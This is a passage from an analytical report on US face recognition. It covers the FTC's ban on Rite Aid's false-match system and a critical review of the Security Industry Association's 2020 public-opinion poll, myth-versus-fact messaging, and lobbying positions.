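Some operators use face recognition to raise alerts automatically, so the algorithm's false positives can directly affect the people it misidentifies. From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used such a system in its shops to identify alleged shoplifters. When it flagged a customer, staff might confront the person or order them to leave. In one case, staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

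In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The FTC found that the system had produced "thousands of false-positive matches", and NIST quotes this phrase in its slides as an example of false positives in operation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FTC also noted higher false positive rates in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

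This casts doubt on Parker's 2020 statement that "we simply aren't seeing instances" of demographic differences affecting high-risk uses in the United States. Rite Aid was using its system at about the time he wrote, although the FTC's findings came almost four years later.

The findings do not show how much of the harm came from the algorithm. Rite Aid used poor photographs, trained its employees badly and placed the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Those locations would have exposed more Black and Asian customers to false accusations even if the software had been equally accurate for every group. They would not by themselves explain why the false positive rate was higher in those shops, but differences in image quality or in how staff ran the system might.

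## What do SIA's opinion poll and public messaging show?

In August 2020, two months after Robert Williams's wrongful arrest became public, SIA commissioned a national opinion poll on facial recognition. The results gave SIA another argument against restrictions, that most Americans supported the technology despite critics' claims of bias.

### The poll and its use in Congress

Schoen Cooperman Research, a polling firm founded by the Democratic campaign consultant Douglas Schoen, interviewed 1,000 adults online from 5 to 7 August and reported a margin of error of 3 percentage points. According to the Security Industry Association's *Extensive New Poll Finds Most Americans Support Facial Recognition*, 59% had a favourable view of the technology and 68% agreed that it can make society safer. Support varied by who was using it, from 75% for airlines and 66% for police to 57% for colleges and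 51% for shops.

SIA's chief executive, Don Erickson, said in the announcement that calls to ban or strictly limit the technology were "clearly out of step" with everyday Americans. Parker used the same phrase when he told Kern that SIA planned to share the results with lawmakers. Two Democratic bills to ban government use were before Congress at the time, and a House member was drafting a moratorium. Kern, who saw the results before publication, reported 70% support for police use, four points above the published figure.

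Schoen said that Americans favoured facial recognition "regardless of their background". However, the published questionnaire, memo and announcement give no results by race, so readers cannot use them to check his claim. Michael King, a computer engineering professor who opposes a ban on police use of the technology, told Kern that he would like to see those results. He doubted that support would be as high among the groups most likely to suffer from false identifications. Only about 120 respondents were Black, so a result for them alone would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

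### What respondents read before they answered

Schoen Cooperman Research's *SIA Facial Recognition Study* (2020) contains the full questionnaire. The 59% favourable rating is the poll's most trustworthy result, because respondents gave it after reading only a neutral description of the technology and a question about how familiar they were with it.

They then had to agree or disagree with eight statements, all of them favourable. The statements included that facial recognition can help find missing people (77% agreed), that it is "highly accurate" (61%) and that it can reduce racial injustice in law enforcement (47%). The 68% figure on safety comes from this list. Surveys of this kind tend to overstate support, since some people agree with whatever statement they are given. Only after the list did respondents say whether they favoured police use. (The published numbering also jumps from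 question 3 to question 5, which may be a slip or a missing question.)

Later questions offered a choice between two views. In one, 54% said that facial recognition was non-invasive and improved policing, while 24% said that it invaded privacy and police should not use it. Three questions later, respondents read that police databases contain only images already on the internet or in public records, but were given no reason for the opposing view. This time 66% called police searches appropriate and 17% objected. Schoen and Cooperman's memo to SIA, *Facial Recognition Study Findings* (2020), reports only the second result, as does SIA's announcement.

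The question on racial bias was the most slanted. It told respondents that eyewitnesses can be prone to racial bias and that the latest software is highly accurate across all races when trained professionals review the results. It then asked whether facial recognition could help reduce racial bias in law enforcement or would have no impact. Respondents could not answer that it might make bias worse. Schoen and Cooperman acknowledge that the 54% who chose "reduce" had first been told about the technology's benefits, but SIA's announcement omits this.

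The poll ended with ten descriptions of facial recognition's benefits. One included the caveat that the technology can be wrong "on occasion", and the next cited accuracy rates "as high as 99%". These descriptions came too late to affect the main results. But no question mentioned wrongful arrests or differences in error rates between groups, so the poll never tested how support changes when people hear about these risks.

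The poll also had no question that mentioned a ban by name, but only 17% to 24% of respondents said that police should not use the technology, which is indirect evidence that a ban on police use would have been unpopular. It had no question about requiring warrants, restricting searches to serious crimes or any other limit. A person can favour police use and still want strict rules for it, so the poll does not support what Erickson and Parker said about strict limits.

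### Other surveys

SIA did have some evidence about public support for limits from an earlier survey, which it cited in *Face Facts*. The Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF, polled 3,151 internet users in December 2018, and Castro reported the results in *Survey*. Of those polled, 26% wanted government to strictly limit facial recognition, 45% disagreed and 29% took neither side. Support fell to 18% if limits came "at the expense of public safety". That wording implies that limits would make people less safe, a point the two sides dispute. SIA's 2020 policy principles cite only the 18% figure.

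Biometric Update's *One in four Americans support strict government limits on facial recognition* cited reports that industry largely funds ITIF, and judged the questions too broad to support specific conclusions. Surveys by the Pew Research Center, which is nonpartisan and takes no policy positions, offer a better comparison. Smith (2019), in *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement*, reported Pew's June 2019 survey of 4,272 adults. Pew Research Center (2022) later asked about widespread police use of facial recognition to monitor crowds and look for possible offenders.

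| Survey | Question about police use | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman Research | Favour or oppose police using it | 66% | 22% |
| Smith | Acceptable for assessing threats in public spaces | 59% | 15% |
| Pew Research Center | Widespread use is a good or bad idea for society | 46% | 27% |
| Castro | Allow for finding suspects if it is correct 80% of the time | 39% | 32% |
| Castro | Allow for finding suspects if it is correct 100% of the time | 59% | 16% |

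More people supported police use than opposed it in every row, so SIA is right about that. The size of the lead depends heavily on the question. In Castro's survey, support was 20 points higher for software that is right every time than for software that is right 80% of the time. *Face Facts* cites that survey without mentioning this difference.

Support also depends on who uses facial recognition. In SIA's poll, 59% favoured tech companies using it, but Smith found that only 36% trusted tech companies to use it responsibly, compared with 56% for police. The questions differ, and people may accept a use of the technology without much trusting whoever is using it.

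Public support also depends on the purpose of the scanning. In Pew Research Center's 2022 report *AI and Human Enhancement*, 63% of respondents accepted police scanning people entering large events such as concerts, but 68% rejected scanning people walking down the street. Seven in ten said a match should not be enough evidence for an arrest if there was a small chance the program was wrong. A slight majority, 51%, worried more that government would regulate police use too little than too much. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that strict limits go against public opinion.

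Pew also published the results by race that SIA's poll lacks. In 2019, 61% of white adults trusted police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 43% of Black adults. King's guess therefore looks sound, although more Black adults trusted the police than distrusted them (34%). The 2022 survey asked whether widespread police use would make policing fairer, and this time respondents could answer that it would make policing less fair. Only 34% of all adults expected fairer policing, compared with 22% of Black adults. Just over half of all adults thought that police would make more false arrests.

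Opinion has since moved a little in SIA's direction. Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) found that 48% of registered voters supported facial recognition in general, up from 42% in 2019. Majorities approved of its use by police, airport security, banks and schools, but only 37% approved of its use by social media companies. The 48% is 11 points below the favourable rating in SIA's poll, though the two polls asked different questions of different populations.

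Polls from 2026 on other kinds of surveillance suggest that opinion remains sensitive to wording and to the agency involved, though the results cited here do not measure support for facial recognition. Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026) describes a survey in which 54% opposed the use of automated licence-plate readers, but nearly 60% wanted to keep existing programmes. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) also found majority opposition to police use of one company's plate-reading cameras. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), 31% said that technology companies should never share customer data with the immigration agency ICE, while 16% said the same about the FBI.

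### Seven in ten believe it works for all races

In its announcement, SIA singles out as significant the finding that 70% of adults think facial recognition accurately identifies people of all races and ethnicities. The same finding comes first in SIA's one-page summary, *New Poll Shows Facial Recognition Technology Adding Value to Security and Convenience* (2020).

The figure combines 23% who said "very accurate" with 47% who said "somewhat accurate". Respondents answered just after reading the statement that the technology is highly accurate, which may have influenced some answers. The effect was probably not large, because Smith found that 73% thought facial recognition was at least somewhat effective at identifying individuals.

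Respondents' belief is not evidence that the technology is accurate. Most had no way of knowing how often an algorithm falsely matches two Black women or two white men, which NIST needs millions of photographs to measure. The question also didn't cover whether the technology works equally well for every group. SIA does describe the result as a belief, and it cited NIST rather than the poll when it wrote to President Biden about accuracy in 2021.

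The finding may be more useful as evidence of how firm public support is. If people favour police use partly because they think the software works for everyone, some may change their minds when they learn of large differences in false match rates. Castro's results on accuracy also suggest this.

### "Misidentification" and "bias" in *Face Facts*

*Face Facts* lists seven "myths" and answers each with "facts". This format lets SIA word the claims it rebuts, and it often words them in extreme terms. Myth 3, for example, is that the technology has "an inherent racial bias that justifies a complete ban". A critic could deny that the bias is inherent and oppose a complete ban, yet still think that many products make more errors on some groups and need regulation.

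Myth 2 is the claim that police can misidentify someone "due solely to facial recognition errors". The Security Industry Association replies that a person makes the final decision, so the software "cannot identify a person as someone they are not". It treats false positives as a normal part of producing a list of candidates. If a search returns three faces and one is the right person, the other two must be wrong.

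That is a fair description of a candidate list, but SIA then defines an inaccurate result as a failure to retrieve the matching photo. This definition covers false negatives but not false positives, where NIST later found the largest differences between groups. It also doesn't fit systems such as Rite Aid's that raise an alert automatically.

SIA also applies a different standard to eyewitnesses. *Face Facts* says mistaken eyewitness identifications were the key factor in 71% of the wrongful convictions later overturned by DNA evidence. This is a serious argument for better tools. But eyewitnesses don't make the final decision either, since police, prosecutors and jurors all judge the evidence afterwards. Those checks failed to catch the witnesses' mistakes in these cases, and they could also miss mistakes made by software.

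The document's claim that uneven performance is not "bias" in the "everyday (versus academic)" sense has a similar problem. In everyday speech, people also call a test or procedure biased when it puts one group at a disadvantage, whatever its designers intended. SIA is right only if bias means prejudice, because an algorithm has no hostility towards anyone.

In its own material, SIA uses "bias" to describe uneven accuracy, which need not involve prejudice. It told poll respondents that eyewitnesses are prone to "racial bias", especially when identifying faces of another race. In its 2020 principles, it warns against "any significant bias in technology performance".

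NIST's term, "demographic differential", avoids this argument over words because it leaves open what caused a difference in error rates, whether anyone intended it and how much harm it does. NIST says that reporting the "gaps and limitations" of current technology is one way its evaluations advance the field. SIA could have adopted the same neutral term in 2019. Saying that a difference is "not bias" invites the reader to think it matters less.

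### What SIA asks of policymakers

SIA has consistently lobbied against bans on facial recognition. In October 2019, it joined a coalition letter to Congress that argued a moratorium could leave NIST with fewer algorithms to test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the letter. The Security Industry Association (2024) later urged Congress to reject a measure that would have stopped the Transportation Security Administration from using the technology.

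SIA's main positive request is for more testing. In a letter to President Biden and Vice President Harris, the Security Industry Association (2021) asked for a larger NIST budget so the agency could test more algorithms, examine demographic differences more often and assess software together with trained human reviewers. It also sought research funding for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. The letter repeated SIA's overly broad claim that high-performing algorithms had "undetectable" differences.

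A month later, SIA and other industry groups asked Congress to modernise NIST's computer systems so that the agency could test cloud-based products, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tech and Business Groups Urge Investment in IT Modernization* (2021). Amazon Rekognition is one such product. More testing would give SIA's members good results to advertise, but it would also expose bad ones, so critics of facial recognition have reason to support the request too.

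SIA's policy principles (Security Industry Association, 2020), released eleven days after the poll's interviews ended, go further than its messaging might suggest. In them, SIA says government agencies should buy only technology that performs well both overall and across demographic groups, and should rely on tests such as NIST's to decide. SIA also wants mandatory training for police users, public policies on use, and no mass surveillance of people whom police have no reason to suspect.

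The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, is more suspicious of the technology than SIA. Biometric Update's *ACM public briefing emphasizes facial recognition risks, SIA argues for responsible policy* quotes its view that systems "should be considered biased absent evidence to the contrary". In practice, both positions would require a vendor to produce evidence before a sale. But SIA calls prescriptive legislation the least flexible way to govern the technology, and its principles set no limit on the difference in accuracy between groups. NIST sets no limit either, so a buyer could follow SIA's principles and still choose an algorithm with a large one.

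Under the principles, police should also never treat a match as positive identification or use it as "the sole basis for an arrest". Seven in ten adults in Pew's survey likewise thought a match was not enough for an arrest. The "sole basis" rule may protect people less than it appears to, because police can satisfy it with a weak second piece of evidence, such as the photo lineup in Robert Dillon's case.
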